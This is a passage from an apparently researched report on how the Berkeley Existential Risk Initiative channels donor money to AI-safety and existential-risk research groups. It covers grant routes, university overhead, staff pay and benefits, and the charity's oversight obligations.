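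In 2026 the lab was also by far the largest group for which BERI received SFF money. Its $1.6 million, including the matching pledge, was about 42% of everything SFF recommended with BERI as the receiving charity, and nearly three times the general support recommended for BERI itself. GovAI left BERI after one much smaller award, so award size alone does not determine when a group sets up its own charity. The lab may prefer to spend its time on research, or may value an administrator that knows its work. Losing the lab would also affect BERI, particularly if the lab pays it a percentage of its grants.

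### Stanford's initiative changes route

At Stanford, SFF also switched from paying the university to paying BERI, but there was no closure or public quarrel to explain the change. Faculty and students launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in May 2020 to work on global catastrophes. It ran talks, discussions and a summer research programme for undergraduates, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Professors Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards also taught a class on preventing human extinction.

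In the second round of 2020, SFF recommended $69,000 from Tallinn and $56,000 from McCaleb, with Stanford University as the receiving charity. In the next round, it recommended $333,000 from Tallinn and $14,000 from McCaleb for BERI's collaboration with the initiative, which raised the total from $125,000 to $347,000. SFF also moved its support for FHI to BERI in that round.

A new initiative run partly by students had good reasons to want BERI's help. Many of its costs were for events and short projects, and a summer programme has to pay a number of people for only a few weeks. BERI could handle this without the initiative having to set up a university appointment for each person. Open Philanthropy also chose to use BERI, recommending $400,000 to it in June 2022 for the initiative's summer fellowships, although it could have paid Stanford.

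Stanford could still take gifts for other researchers. In 2024 SFF's Initiative Committee recommended that $400,000 of Tallinn's money go to Stanford for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work on the effects of advanced AI. A gift to the university suited Brynjolfsson, an established professor, well enough, but the student-run programmes needed someone to do their administration, which such a gift would not have provided.

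The move to BERI made some of the initiative's money harder to see. The EA Forum entry, which gives totals up to June 2022, lists $125,000 from SFF, the sum of the two awards paid to Stanford. It omits the $347,000 that SFF had recommended through BERI in 2021, so its total is only about a quarter of what SFF recommended.

SFF has not listed another award for the initiative as a whole. The initiative's name next appeared in the second round of 2023, in an award for a training programme that had grown out of it.

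### MATS becomes a charity

That programme was MATS, short for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars. It trains people for careers in AI safety through a period of research under an experienced mentor. SFF has recommended $1.37 million of Tallinn's money for it.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round of 2023 | SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program | $345,000 | BERI |
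| Second round of 2023 | MATS London Ltd | $97,000 | BERI |
| 2024 | MATS Research | $639,000 | MATS Research, Inc. |
| 2025 | MATS Research | $289,000 | MATS Research, Inc. |

"SERI" in the first row is the Stanford initiative. MATS still had "SERI" in its name in 2023, but the money went to BERI. A year later MATS had its own charity and had dropped "SERI" from its name.

The table shows that BERI received the money, but its other work for MATS has to be inferred from what such a programme needs. Before scholars can start, someone has to rent a workspace and pay the organisers. The scholars need money to live on, and a donor needs a charity that will accept the grant and account for the spending. A programme that is not a legal entity cannot do these things in its own name. Its organisers could sign the contracts themselves, but would then be personally liable if the money ran out or a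 scholar sued.

MATS used BERI, an existing charity, as its legal home. BERI could sign agreements for the programme and pay its bills from money set aside for MATS, while the organisers chose the scholars and mentors. BERI had long done similar hiring and buying for university groups, but this help was more important to MATS because it had no university of its own.

The London row is slightly different because MATS London seems to have had a legal form already. "Ltd" marks a British limited company, which can sign a lease and employ people. SFF still sent its award through BERI, probably because an ordinary company is not a charity. BERI could take a charitable grant and make sure the company spent it for a charitable purpose. For the London branch, BERI's tax status may have mattered more than its payroll.

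Because BERI received grants for the programme, MATS could keep running while its organisers set up a charity. They had to form a corporation, appoint a board and obtain tax-exempt status, then arrange their own payroll and accounts. Once the new charity, MATS Research, Inc., was ready, SFF could name it as the recipient, as it did in 2024.

MATS had also become large for an organisation of BERI's size to host. BERI began 2024 with two full-time core staff, up from one a year earlier, and was working with 37 university groups. In the second round of 2023, SFF recommended $442,000 for the two MATS entries and $60,000 in general support for BERI. With that much funding, MATS could afford its own administrators, and it had good reason to want staff who worked on nothing else.

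MATS could leave more easily than FHI because its scholars came for the training and mentors, not for an Oxford post. It moved directly from BERI to its own charity and did not need a faculty to transfer scholars' contracts or let it keep its name. GovAI had also left a university, but it first had to find another charity to house it.

MATS now has to find its own money when funding falls short. The amount SFF recommended for it fell by more than half in 2025, and MATS does not appear in the 2026 list. As with CHAI, its absence may mean only that it did not apply.

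## Newer faculty laboratories, helped by BERI or paid directly

Most professors who came to BERI after 2020 needed less from it than MATS did. They already had a university to employ their staff and hold their grants, and they wanted help with tasks the university did slowly or not at all. BERI gave this help for free and took on more groups every year. Over the same period, SFF sent money directly to more than a dozen universities for faculty laboratories, usually in larger amounts. One laboratory, at the University of Chicago, has received money both through BERI and directly from SFF.

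### What BERI offered

BERI's university work before May 2020 was at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. That month it invited applications from research groups and individual academics working on "long-termist" projects, which aim to improve the far future. It repeated the call in each of the next three summers. By 2023 it had dropped the term "long-termist" and asked for research that fitted its mission, so a roboticist who worked on safety could apply without taking a view on the far future.

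A professor whose application succeeded in 2023 became a "trial collaborator". The professor received no grant but could ask BERI to buy equipment, software or food, pay for taxis, or hire an expert to help with the research. BERI arranged and paid for whatever it approved. The trial presumably also showed BERI how much a group used its help before it promised more, much as a short contract had let it try out an engineer for CHAI.

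Applicants did not have to work at a famous university. Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* records a project on the existential risks of AI that ran from January to December 2021. Teesside, in the north-east of England, was almost certainly not among the twenty or so universities Adam Gleave had in mind when he argued for funding Krueger at Cambridge. BERI's help cost far less than starting a laboratory, so BERI could be less selective.

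Some of these collaborations cost very little. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for BERI to support the Algorithmic Alignment Group, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. That $10,000 a year could cover software, equipment and occasional help, but not anyone's salary. For the InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley, where Anca Dragan studied how AI systems can work with and around people, Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 to BERI and also made a gift to the university. It had also divided its support for CHAI between BERI and the university.

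Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups in 2024. If each new group cost as much as Hadfield-Menell's collaboration, the grant would have supported seven for a year.

### From 14 groups to more than 100

BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and 22 by July. In 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year, and by January 2024 it was working with 37 university groups.

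The amount of help grew too, from a total of over $4 million since 2017 by BERI's May 2022 call to over $6 million by its call the next summer. Split evenly among 22 to 37 groups, about $2 million in a little over a year would be $55,000 to $90,000 each. But the average is misleading because a few groups had full-time engineers or analysts on BERI's payroll, and one engineer could cost more than several professors' equipment and software together.

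One person ran BERI until 2023, when a deputy joined. BERI said in October 2024 that its other employees and contractors all worked inside the research groups and took no part in running the charity. This kept BERI's own costs low but left two people responsible for contracts, payroll and purchases for 37 groups.

By April 2026 BERI had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. It said its grants for 2025 came to over $8.26 million. Its home page that year gave all-time totals of more than 150 groups and projects, 550 people and $33 million in programme spending. These figures can't be compared directly with the 37 groups of 2024, because they include projects outside universities. The years of fastest growth are also the least documented, since in July 2025 the latest annual report on BERI's *Transparency* page, where it posts its accounts, was still the one for 2023.

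BERI used to describe university groups as its "primary focus". In 2026 it listed fiscally sponsored projects alongside them, and offered both financial management, personnel administration and help with legal compliance. The main difference is how much each depends on BERI. A professor would still have a laboratory if BERI stopped buying software for them, but a sponsored project would have to find another charity before it could accept a grant or pay its staff.

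SFF's awards reflect the change. In 2026 it recommended $580,000 for the ILINA Program, $460,000 for GreenEarth and $225,000 for the Conflict Superintelligence Institute, counting matching pledges. BERI was the receiving charity for all three, and SFF lists none of them under a university. They made up $1.27 million, a third of what SFF recommended through BERI that year. The only award SFF still called a BERI collaboration was $57,000 for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Groups connected with universities still accounted for more of the earmarked money, almost $2 million, but about four-fifths of that was for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which probably relies on BERI as its legal home, as a sponsored project does.

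The extra work is considerable. In April 2026, BERI advertised for a new deputy director to handle accounts, international compliance, contractors and grants, a job it said would be five or six separate roles at a larger organisation. It wanted someone who could run BERI alone within two years.

### What its users thought in 2022

BERI has published one systematic test of whether its help makes a difference. In January 2022 it sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 collaborations. It had helped 47 of them during 2021 and chose the others because they had worked closely with it before. Twenty-eight people replied, just under half.

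| Effect of BERI's help | Average share of projects | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| The project would probably not have happened without it | 35% | 28 |
| The project would have happened, but more slowly or with more effort | 54% | 28 |
| BERI made the project slower or more difficult | 1% | 23 |

BERI's help apparently made little difference on the 11% of projects not covered by the first two rows. The last row reflects the answer of one person, who said that BERI had hindered 20% of their projects. The other 22 people said it had hindered none of theirs.

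BERI averaged the answers by person, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. Suppose one professor had a single project with BERI, which would not have happened otherwise, and another had nine that would all have gone ahead anyway. The first answers 100% and the second 0%, so the average is 50%, although only one project in ten depended on BERI. The average can just as easily be too low. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that its figures assumed everyone had the same number of projects, and that this was false.

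The 30 people who did not reply may also have cared less about BERI's help. If all of them would have said that none of their projects depended on it, the 35% would fall to 17%. Even under that deliberately harsh assumption, the result would still be useful for a small charity. The figure for harm is less reliable. If the five people who skipped that question had each answered 20%, the average would have been about 4%. They may have skipped it because they had nothing to report, or because they did not want to criticise a free service.

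Even honest respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI. Someone who remembers arguing with a purchasing office may conclude too quickly that a project would have failed, when a determined student would have got the equipment a month later. The 54% is easier to believe, because BERI only had to be quicker or less trouble than the university for it to be true. Most of the comments support it. Users praised BERI's speed and how little paperwork it required, and one described the university processes it replaced as "incredibly painful or impossible".

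The comments included few complaints. One person found BERI's advice good about 90% of the time and wished they had sometimes followed their own instincts. Another's only complaint was that there wasn't more of BERI. BERI removed identifying details from the comments and left out one that it could not make anonymous.

Several users thanked a particular contact at BERI, often for replying quickly. BERI had one core employee at the time, so the survey may have measured that person's abilities as much as the value of the arrangement. An organisation with more than 115 collaborations cannot be sure of giving every professor the same attention, and the 2022 answers are weak evidence about the service in 2026.

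The survey also did not measure the projects' value. A software library that other laboratories used for years and a workshop with no lasting effect would each have counted as one project. BERI nevertheless pointed applicants to the results in its 2022 call and again in 2023. The results were good enough for a professor deciding whether to accept free help, but a donor comparing BERI with a gift to the university also needed to know the cost and value of the projects.

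### The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research centre at UC Berkeley, works on digital security and on how companies and governments should manage the risks of AI. SFF recommended $522,000 for CLTC's collaboration with BERI in the first round of 2023, nothing in 2024, $141,000 in 2025 and $57,000 in 2026. All $720,000 came from Tallinn and went to BERI, and it was enough to employ experienced staff for years. Among the awards that SFF labels as BERI collaborations, only those for CHAI add up to more.

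Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended almost as much again in a single grant, giving BERI $713,000 to develop risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards. It made an additional grant to CLTC for related work. A risk management framework sets out how an organisation should find and reduce the dangers of a system, for example what to test before release and who can stop the release if a test goes badly. A standard puts such advice in a form that a company can adopt and an auditor can check.

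The work needed policy analysts more than it needed students or computers. The best-paid person in BERI's 2023 tax filing was Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst, who earned $191,652. In November 2023, CLTC published a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI models, with Barrett as first author. The guide adapts the broader AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, to these models.

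BERI's contribution is clearer here than in most of its engineers' work for CHAI, because the analyst on its payroll wrote much of the guide. The guide's effect is harder to judge. It is voluntary, so it reduces risk only if developers follow it or a government or standards body borrows from it, and they may have several similar documents to choose from.

SFF's $522,000 would have covered a salary like Barrett's for about two years and eight months, before payroll taxes and other costs, and the $57,000 for less than four months. BERI could not have kept a senior analyst on the 2026 award alone, so the collaboration must have needed money from Open Philanthropy or another source. Open Philanthropy's grant may also help explain the smaller awards, since SFF's recommenders had less reason to add to it.

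A university can also employ policy analysts, so BERI's advantage was probably faster hiring, as with CHAI's engineers. CLTC let the work carry Berkeley's name and be done alongside other technology policy researchers, which an analyst working alone would not have had.

### Three sets of initials

SFF lists three smaller BERI collaborations only by their initials.

| Award | Round | Amount | Probable group |
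|---|---|---|---|
| BERI-ALL | Second round of 2022 | $150,000 | Autonomous Learning Laboratory, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| BERI-SRL | Second round of 2023 | $52,000 | Safe Robotics Laboratory, Princeton |
| BERI-DMIP | 2024 | $66,000 | Not clear |

SRL is the easiest to identify because its initials match those of the Safe Robotics Laboratory, Fernández Fisac's laboratory at Princeton, for which BERI hires staff. The part-time assistant that BERI advertised for there in 2026 would cost at most $26,000 a year, so $52,000 would pay for at least two years of such help. The appointment was initially for six months, and BERI expected to extend it if fundraising went well. A professor who uses BERI avoids the university's hiring rules but still has to find money for the post.

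The evidence for ALL is weaker. The University of Massachusetts Amherst has an Autonomous Learning Laboratory, and Give Freely, a charity directory, lists the university as a BERI partner. No comparable evidence links DMIP to a group.

According to Grantable, which compiles American tax filings, Founders Pledge paid BERI $318,000 in 2022 for its collaborations with CHAI and ALL. That is exactly the total of the two grants SFF had recommended, $168,000 and $150,000, so both were evidently paid. Founders Pledge also passes on donors' money, and here it seems to have passed Tallinn's to BERI.

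The next year's figures match less closely. SFF had recommended $1.25 million in 2023 for BERI's collaborations with CHAI and CLTC and the London branch of MATS, but the payment covering them was $881,000. BERI may have received the rest earlier as speculation grants, or in a separate payment. The difference is a reason to treat the amounts in SFF's table as good estimates, rather than exact records, of what a group received in a given year.

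### Laboratories paid directly

Many faculty laboratories got SFF money directly rather than through BERI. These are the main ones outside the groups at Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford. Tallinn gave all of the money except $27,000, which Moskovitz gave to Cornell's LIL Lab.

| Round | Laboratory or group | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of 2022 | Laboratory for Social Minds | $244,000 | Carnegie Mellon University |
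| Second round of 2022 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $309,000 | University of Wisconsin Foundation |
| First round of 2023 | Roman Yampolskiy's Cybersecurity Lab | $274,000 | University of Louisville Foundation |
| Second round of 2023 | Tegmark group | $223,000 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Second round of 2023 | Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Group | $83,000 | Federation University Australia |
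| 2024 | AI Governance Lab | $326,000 | Brown University |
| 2024 | Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab | $480,000 | Australian National University |
| 2024 | Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab | $163,000 | University of Rhode Island's foundation |
| 2025 | Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab | $170,000 | Cornell University |
| 2026 | LIL Lab | $460,000 | Cornell University |
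| 2026 | Civic Machines Lab | $170,000 | Technical University of Munich |

These eleven awards total $2.9 million, about four times what SFF recommended for CLTC through BERI. The median award was $244,000, while none of the three collaborations known by their initials received more than $150,000. The difference makes sense if professors used money paid to the university for their main costs, such as students, and BERI for extras. The Long-Term Future Fund once set aside $250,000 for a single doctorate in Britain. At that price, the Australian National University's award would have paid for almost two doctorates, and the $66,000 for DMIP would have paid for about a quarter of one.

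The size of a grant does not always explain whether it went through BERI or directly to a university. CLTC received $522,000 through BERI, more than any award in the table. Some very small sums went directly to universities, including $5,000 in 2026 for a project on formal epistemology and AI safety at Vanderbilt and $15,000 for a workshop at Berkeley. BERI could have handled the workshop, since the first event it staffed for CHAI was also a workshop. The organisers may not have known about BERI, or may have had a capable administrator and not needed its help.

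Unlike Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, the foreign universities in the table received their awards without going through an American fundraising charity. Direct payment is more awkward when a project belongs to two universities. SFF split its 2025 award to the language-processing group of Toronto and Michigan equally between the two universities. In the 2024 round on AI chips, it recommended that the Future of Life Institute and the investor Blake Borgeson give $233,000 to a joint project, with two-thirds going to Worcester Polytechnic Institute and one-third to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each university holds its share under its own rules, so if the researchers at one run short, moving money from the other requires an agreement between two university offices. BERI could have held the whole sum and spent it wherever the project needed it.

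If ALL is the Autonomous Learning Laboratory, one group at Amherst received SFF money through BERI in 2022 and another received it directly two years later. In that case, the route varied by group within Amherst, as it did at Berkeley.

It is much harder to say what the laboratories did with the money. SFF describes every award in the table as general support, and for Wisconsin it names neither a professor nor a subject. Brown could have spent its $326,000 on students, computers or a conference and the entry would look the same. A laboratory with several donors could also credit SFF with almost anything it did that year. Both routes have this problem because they let professors decide how to spend the money.

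Repeated awards would at least suggest that recommenders liked the results. None of the eleven laboratories appears twice in the table, though Carnegie Mellon's had received $11,000 in 2021. Cornell appears twice, but for different laboratories. Each new panel seems to have found different professors to fund, which spread Tallinn's money among more universities but gave none of these laboratories a dependable income.

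### Chicago changes route

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago is the clearest case of a faculty group that moved from direct payment to BERI, and one of the few whose plans for an SFF award are public. In the first round of 2023, SFF recommended giving XLab $380,000 of Tallinn's money, with the university as the receiving charity. The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) lists a grant of the same amount and describes its purpose. The two entries probably describe the same grant, although SFF names Tallinn as the source and the institute lists it as one of its own.

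XLab was then trying to interest students and professors in existential risk, and planned to do so through a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and a summer research fellowship. It hoped eventually to have its own faculty research groups and offer an undergraduate minor. Only a university can give academic credit, so it made sense to pay the University of Chicago directly.

Open Philanthropy also paid the university at first. It supported the summer fellowship, in which undergraduate and graduate students do their own research on AI and other existential risks. These are the two funders' published awards since 2023.

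| Date | Funder | To the university | To BERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 | None |
| First round of 2023 | SFF | $380,000 | None |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $301,800 | None |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $244,728 | About $136,000 |
| 2026 | SFF | None | $329,000 |

The change began with Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it recommended two grants totaling $380,800, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025). It divided them between Chicago and BERI. SFF then sent its whole 2026 award to BERI.

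Neither funder has published a reason. BERI may have been convenient for a summer fellowship, as it seems to have been for the one at Stanford. But Open Philanthropy paid for Chicago's fellowship through the university in 2023 and again in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024), so the university was evidently able to run it. XLab may have found going through the university slow or expensive, or may have wanted BERI for only some of the costs. The 2025 division would fit that last explanation, but the 2026 award would fit it only if the laboratory already had enough money at the university for everything else.

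The donors also changed. Tallinn supplied all of SFF's $380,000 in 2023 but only $19,000 of the $329,000 in 2026. The other $310,000 came from Moskovitz, whose foundation funds Open Philanthropy's grants and so had already sent BERI money for XLab. By 2026 XLab had a working arrangement with BERI that Moskovitz's foundation had used, so the laboratory may have asked SFF to pay BERI simply because that was now easier.

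## What each route costs in overhead, employment and oversight

A university and BERI keep different shares of a grant, employ people on different terms and check spending in different ways. But Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory may have chosen BERI simply because it was easier to deal with.

### What universities deduct

A university can charge overhead on gifts as well as on sponsored grants. Brandeis University, for example, charges 20% on gifts under its *Gift Overhead Assessment* to help pay for buildings, payroll, human resources, computing and campus security. It exempts spending on building projects and on financial aid that reduces tuition, so the charge applies to a programmer's salary but may not apply to a student's tuition waiver. Brandeis does not appear in SFF's table, and Berkeley's fee may be very different.

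Other universities also keep part of what donors give. The University of Pennsylvania's *2234 Indirect Cost Recovery* (2015) allows schools and centres to retain a portion of gifts for particular programmes. Caltech's *Administration of philanthropic contributions endowed and current use restricted* (2026) justifies the institute's deduction on the grounds that researchers with good ideas still need facilities, instruments and operational support.

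Sponsored grants can carry a much higher charge. American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government, and at research universities it is often more than 50% of a project's direct costs. Private funders may refuse to pay that much. One has a non-negotiable limit of 10% of direct costs for universities and typically allows other organisations 15%, according to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*. A charity like BERI could therefore charge this funder a higher percentage than a university could.

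A low limit on overhead does not always reduce spending on administration. When a charity pays less than the federal rate, Arizona State University tells its staff to budget for office supplies and project-related administrative support as direct costs, so the funder still pays for some of the same things.

Recipients can normally spend some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) general support on overhead, but only one entry in SFF's table mentions overhead. That entry is the $4 million that the Initiative Committee recommended for Mila in 2024, "a portion of which may be allocated for related overhead costs". SFF did not specify the portion. If overhead were 10% of direct costs, it would be about $364,000, more than SFF recommended for nine of the eleven faculty laboratories that it paid directly.

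### Following $100,000

Suppose a professor has $100,000 to spend on a programmer. How much is left after overhead depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Assumed charge | Left for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to the university | 20%, as at Brandeis | $80,000 to $83,333 |
| Sponsored grant with a limit on overhead | 10% of direct costs | $90,909 |
| Sponsored grant without a limit | 50% of direct costs, for illustration | $66,667 |
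| Free BERI collaboration | None | $100,000 |
| BERI fiscal sponsorship | 5% to 15% of the grant | $85,000 to $95,000 |

The first amount is a range because a university could take 20% of the gift or add 20% to each dollar the professor spends. Similarly, a charge of 10% of direct costs splits the $100,000 into $90,909 for direct costs and $9,091 for the charge.

The last row is an estimate based on other sponsors' fees, because BERI's home page offers fiscal sponsorship without giving a price. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives a typical range of 5% to 15%. Sponsors usually charge 10% to 15% when they take a project in-house and handle all its administration, and 4% to 9% when they only process donations. Ashgro, which receives SFF awards for many AI safety projects, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. Convergence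 Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* gives a fee of about 7% of a project's spending, which would leave about $93,500.

The free collaboration is the best deal for the professor, assuming BERI spends the whole $100,000 on the programmer. But BERI's staff still have to draw up the contract and run the payroll. In 2024 BERI spent about $5,800 on management and fundraising for every $100,000 of programme spending. A donor who supports both the laboratory and BERI can count the programmer as costing nearly $106,000.

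Some donations may be charged overhead by both BERI and a university. BERI granted Stanford University $250,000 in 2024, according to its tax filing on Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' filings. If Stanford charged a fee on that grant, the donor paid for administration at both institutions.

### Who pays for the free service

SFF has recommended $982,000 in general support for BERI, $654,000 of it from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz. It recommended $247,000 in the second round of 2020, $60,000 in the second round of 2023, $126,000 in 2024 and $549,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 in general support, on top of its earlier $150,000 for new collaborations.

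BERI also earned $132,996 in interest and investment income in 2024, some of it presumably on grants it had received but not yet spent. It took in another $673,250 for services, but its filing does not list who paid. If some of this came from sponsored projects' fees, those projects were helping to pay for the free service BERI gives professors.

BERI's 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy gives an early estimate of its overhead. BERI requested $403,890, of which $162,490 was for its own core staff over a year and a half and $241,400 was for contractors at CHAI. This comes to about 67 cents for core staff per dollar for contractors. The ratio overstates the cost of helping CHAI, because BERI expected the same core staff to serve other groups. BERI also said it could use a further $245,810, all for contractors, which would have reduced the core staff's share of the budget from 40% to 25%.

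BERI has since become much larger, and its later accounts look far better.

| Budget or year | Core or management costs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 proposal | $162,490 | $403,890 | 40% |
| 2017 proposal with the extra contractors | $162,490 | $649,700 | 25% |
| 2023 | $746,393 | $6,952,488 | 10.7% |
| 2023, without a returned grant | $356,648 | $6,562,743 | 5.4% |
| 2024 | $417,333 | $7,565,461 | 5.5% |
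| 2024, with both executive directors' full pay | $561,906 | $7,565,461 | 7.4% |
| The same, without grants to others | $561,906 | $5,023,806 | 11.2% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are management and fundraising costs from BERI's tax filings, and the totals match its audited statements. The 2023 filing, also on Siviq, includes $389,745 in grant money that BERI returned and recorded as a management cost. BERI did not spend that money on management, so 5.4% is the better figure for 2023.

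Even so, BERI's efficiency improved less than the fall from 40% to about 5% suggests. In 2017 its core budget covered everyone who ran the charity. In 2024 BERI counted about half of its two executive directors' pay as programme costs, presumably for time they spent on particular groups. This is normal accounting, but counting all their pay as core costs would raise the 2024 share to 7.4%.

BERI's 2024 spending also included $2.5 million in grants, of which $1.5 million went to MATS's new charity. Making a large grant to another organisation takes much less work than employing people and buying equipment for it. Without these grants, core costs come to 11.2% of spending, within the 10% to 15% that full-service sponsors usually charge. These costs therefore look ordinary for this kind of work, and BERI doesn't charge its collaborators for them because donors cover them separately.

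MATS also lowered management's share of BERI's costs in 2023. It accounted for $3.7 million, or 60%, of BERI's programme spending that year, and both MATS co-directors were on BERI's payroll. Without MATS, the same management spending would have been 12.6% of BERI's costs instead of 5.4%. The university groups benefited from sharing BERI's administrative costs with one very large project.

BERI's accounts leave out a substantial cost, because the university provides the desk, electricity and internet connection for a BERI engineer who works in a Berkeley laboratory. The overhead charge on a gift to the university helps to cover these, but when the donor pays BERI instead, the university may have to cover them from other income. Some of the donor's saving is then a cost to the university, which is the strongest reason for Caltech and others to take a share of gifts.

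### Pay, benefits and job security

BERI can often hire more quickly than a university, as its early work for CHAI showed, and it can set salaries outside the university's pay scales. In 2024 it paid Anthony Barrett, the policy analyst who worked on Berkeley's AI risk guide, a salary of $212,733, over $60,000 more than either of BERI's executive directors earned. A machine learning engineer earned $155,625. Professors who compete with technology companies for staff may value the freedom to set salaries as much as the faster hiring.

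BERI's benefits were modest. It employed 36 people at some point in 2024 and contributed a total of $919 to their pensions, after contributing nothing in 2023. Benefits and pensions together cost about $113,000 in 2024, or less than 9% of salaries. Some of the 36 probably worked part-time or for only a few months, so these figures do not show what a full-time employee received. But American universities commonly offer full-time staff a retirement plan with substantial employer contributions.

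The difference affects how much salary the professor's $100,000 can cover. BERI's payroll taxes and benefits added about 16% to salaries in 2024, so the money would cover a salary of roughly $86,000. If a university took a 20% gift fee and its payroll taxes and benefits added 35% to salaries, the remaining $80,000 would cover a salary of about $59,000. The programmer would take home much more through BERI, partly because BERI would put almost nothing into a pension.

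Contractors usually have even less protection. In the United States they normally pay their own payroll taxes and arrange their own health insurance, and BERI can end a short contract without having to find them other work. In 2024 BERI spent $1.25 million on outside services, which include contractors, and about $1.3 million on salaries. Contracting may be ideal for a student who wants a few weeks of paid programming, but someone who does the same job for years as a contractor gives up considerable protection and benefits.

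BERI's employees depend on particular grants. BERI spent $1.8 million more than it received in 2024 and ended the year with $4.3 million in net assets. Donors had restricted all but $891,498 of this to particular purposes. That amount would have covered about seven months of salaries, so BERI could not have kept many engineers on after their groups' grants ran out. Universities also end grant-funded jobs when the money stops, but they have other posts that a programmer might move into. Even so, a university contract protects its holder only until it expires, as FHI's staff found when their faculty declined to renew their contracts.

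A university is usually the better employer for someone who needs a visa to work in the United States. Universities can apply for H-1B visas, a common permit for skilled workers, outside the annual cap that most other employers face. BERI advertised for a deputy director in April 2026, at $110,000 to $150,000 a year, and required applicants to have US work authorization already.

BERI has more to offer people who stay abroad. It reported 33 workers outside the United States in 2024, 25 of them in Europe. Universities can find it difficult to employ people abroad. The University of Colorado requires anyone who works for it while living permanently outside the country to be employed by the company Safeguard Global, according to its *Hiring Global Worker FAQ*. The company arranges benefits under local law and handles visas and work permits. Colorado also uses a separate legal employer for some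 of its workers, but the university chose the company and set the terms.

A programmer employed by BERI also does not automatically get the identity card, network account and library access that university staff get. The department has to grant the programmer some kind of visitor status, which may have to be renewed. BERI can pay someone to work with students every day, but it cannot make that person their official supervisor or thesis examiner. Supervising students can matter a lot to a researcher who hopes for an academic career, and much less to an engineer who plans to go into industry.

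### When BERI does the spending

When BERI pays for something, the professor is still a university employee and the university's rules on research conduct still apply. But the university doesn't make the checks it normally makes when it approves a payment or contract.

Purchasing is the simplest case. If a professor asks the university to buy transcription software for interviews, the purchasing office may check the price, whether the professor has a financial interest in the seller, and where the seller stores the recordings. If BERI buys the software instead, the university may not know the laboratory uses it. BERI can make the same checks, but a small charity working with more than 100 groups cannot know every university's rules in detail.

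At the end of 2024, BERI owned equipment that had originally cost $708,508. This probably included computers for CHAI, since Open Philanthropy had paid BERI to help build a cluster for the centre. If a group stops working with BERI, the two have to agree on who keeps the machines the group uses, and the university may never have recorded them as being in its buildings.

Research on people needs more care. A professor at an American university who uses BERI's money to run a study such as a survey or an experiment with volunteers normally still needs approval from the university's ethics board. The risk is greater when a BERI contractor collects the data, because the university did not hire the contractor and may not have trained them. The professor then has to tell the board who is doing the work.

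Intellectual property can be harder to sort out. Universities usually claim rights in at least some of what their staff invent. A charity normally owns the code its employees write for their jobs, while contractors generally keep the rights to theirs unless they sign them away. A program written by one of each could therefore have three owners. Fiscal sponsorship strengthens the sponsor's position. Superbloom (2026), a design charity that sponsors other projects, owns the intellectual property of any project it takes fully in-house unless a written agreement provides otherwise. SFF's default requirement to release software under permissive licences reduces the problem for its grants, because anyone can use the code whoever owns it.

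The university may also need to know about BERI's help when its researchers apply for public money. Federal agencies require applicants to disclose their other research support, which can include staff or equipment that others pay for. The agencies use this to check whether another funder is already paying for the same work and whether a researcher has promised too much time. The university's research office can easily find a grant in the university's accounts, but it may not know about a BERI engineer unless the professor reports it.

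Misconduct complaints can also involve both institutions. BERI has a code of conduct for its employees and contractors, and takes complaints through its executive director or, anonymously, through an outside mediator. If a student complained about a BERI contractor, the university could bar the contractor from its buildings, but only BERI could end the contract, so the student might have to explain the incident to both.

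### BERI's own obligations

Under the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sponsored Project Information* (2020), a fiscal sponsor cannot be a "mere conduit" and must control how a project manages and spends its money. BERI must therefore check a sponsored project's bills before paying them, and it must be able to refuse a payment that does not serve a charitable purpose, even if the donor and the project's leader both want it.

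Before BERI makes a grant, it signs an agreement on how the recipient will use the money, and it later reviews a report on the spending. It also checks foreign individuals against the US government's sanctions list. These are sensible basic controls, but in its tax filing BERI describes them only for grants. A professor's request for software or a contractor goes through whatever process BERI has for its own purchases.

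BERI also has to publish more about itself than a laboratory does. Its yearly tax filing is public and includes its income, its main kinds of spending, its directors' pay and its larger grants to other organisations. BERI also posts its bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy and audited accounts on its transparency page. By July 2025 the page had audits for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023, only a review (a lighter examination than an audit) for 2019, and neither for 2018.

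The filings contain little about individual groups. In 2024 BERI reported a single sum of $3.73 million for its main collaborations, which covered groups at seven named universities, and $196,602 for its trial collaborations. The filings list what BERI's directors earned but not how much it spent on CHAI. Universities do not usually publish accounts for each laboratory either, but members of the public can request some of a public university's records under state law. Such a law applies to Berkeley but generally not to BERI, which is a private charity.

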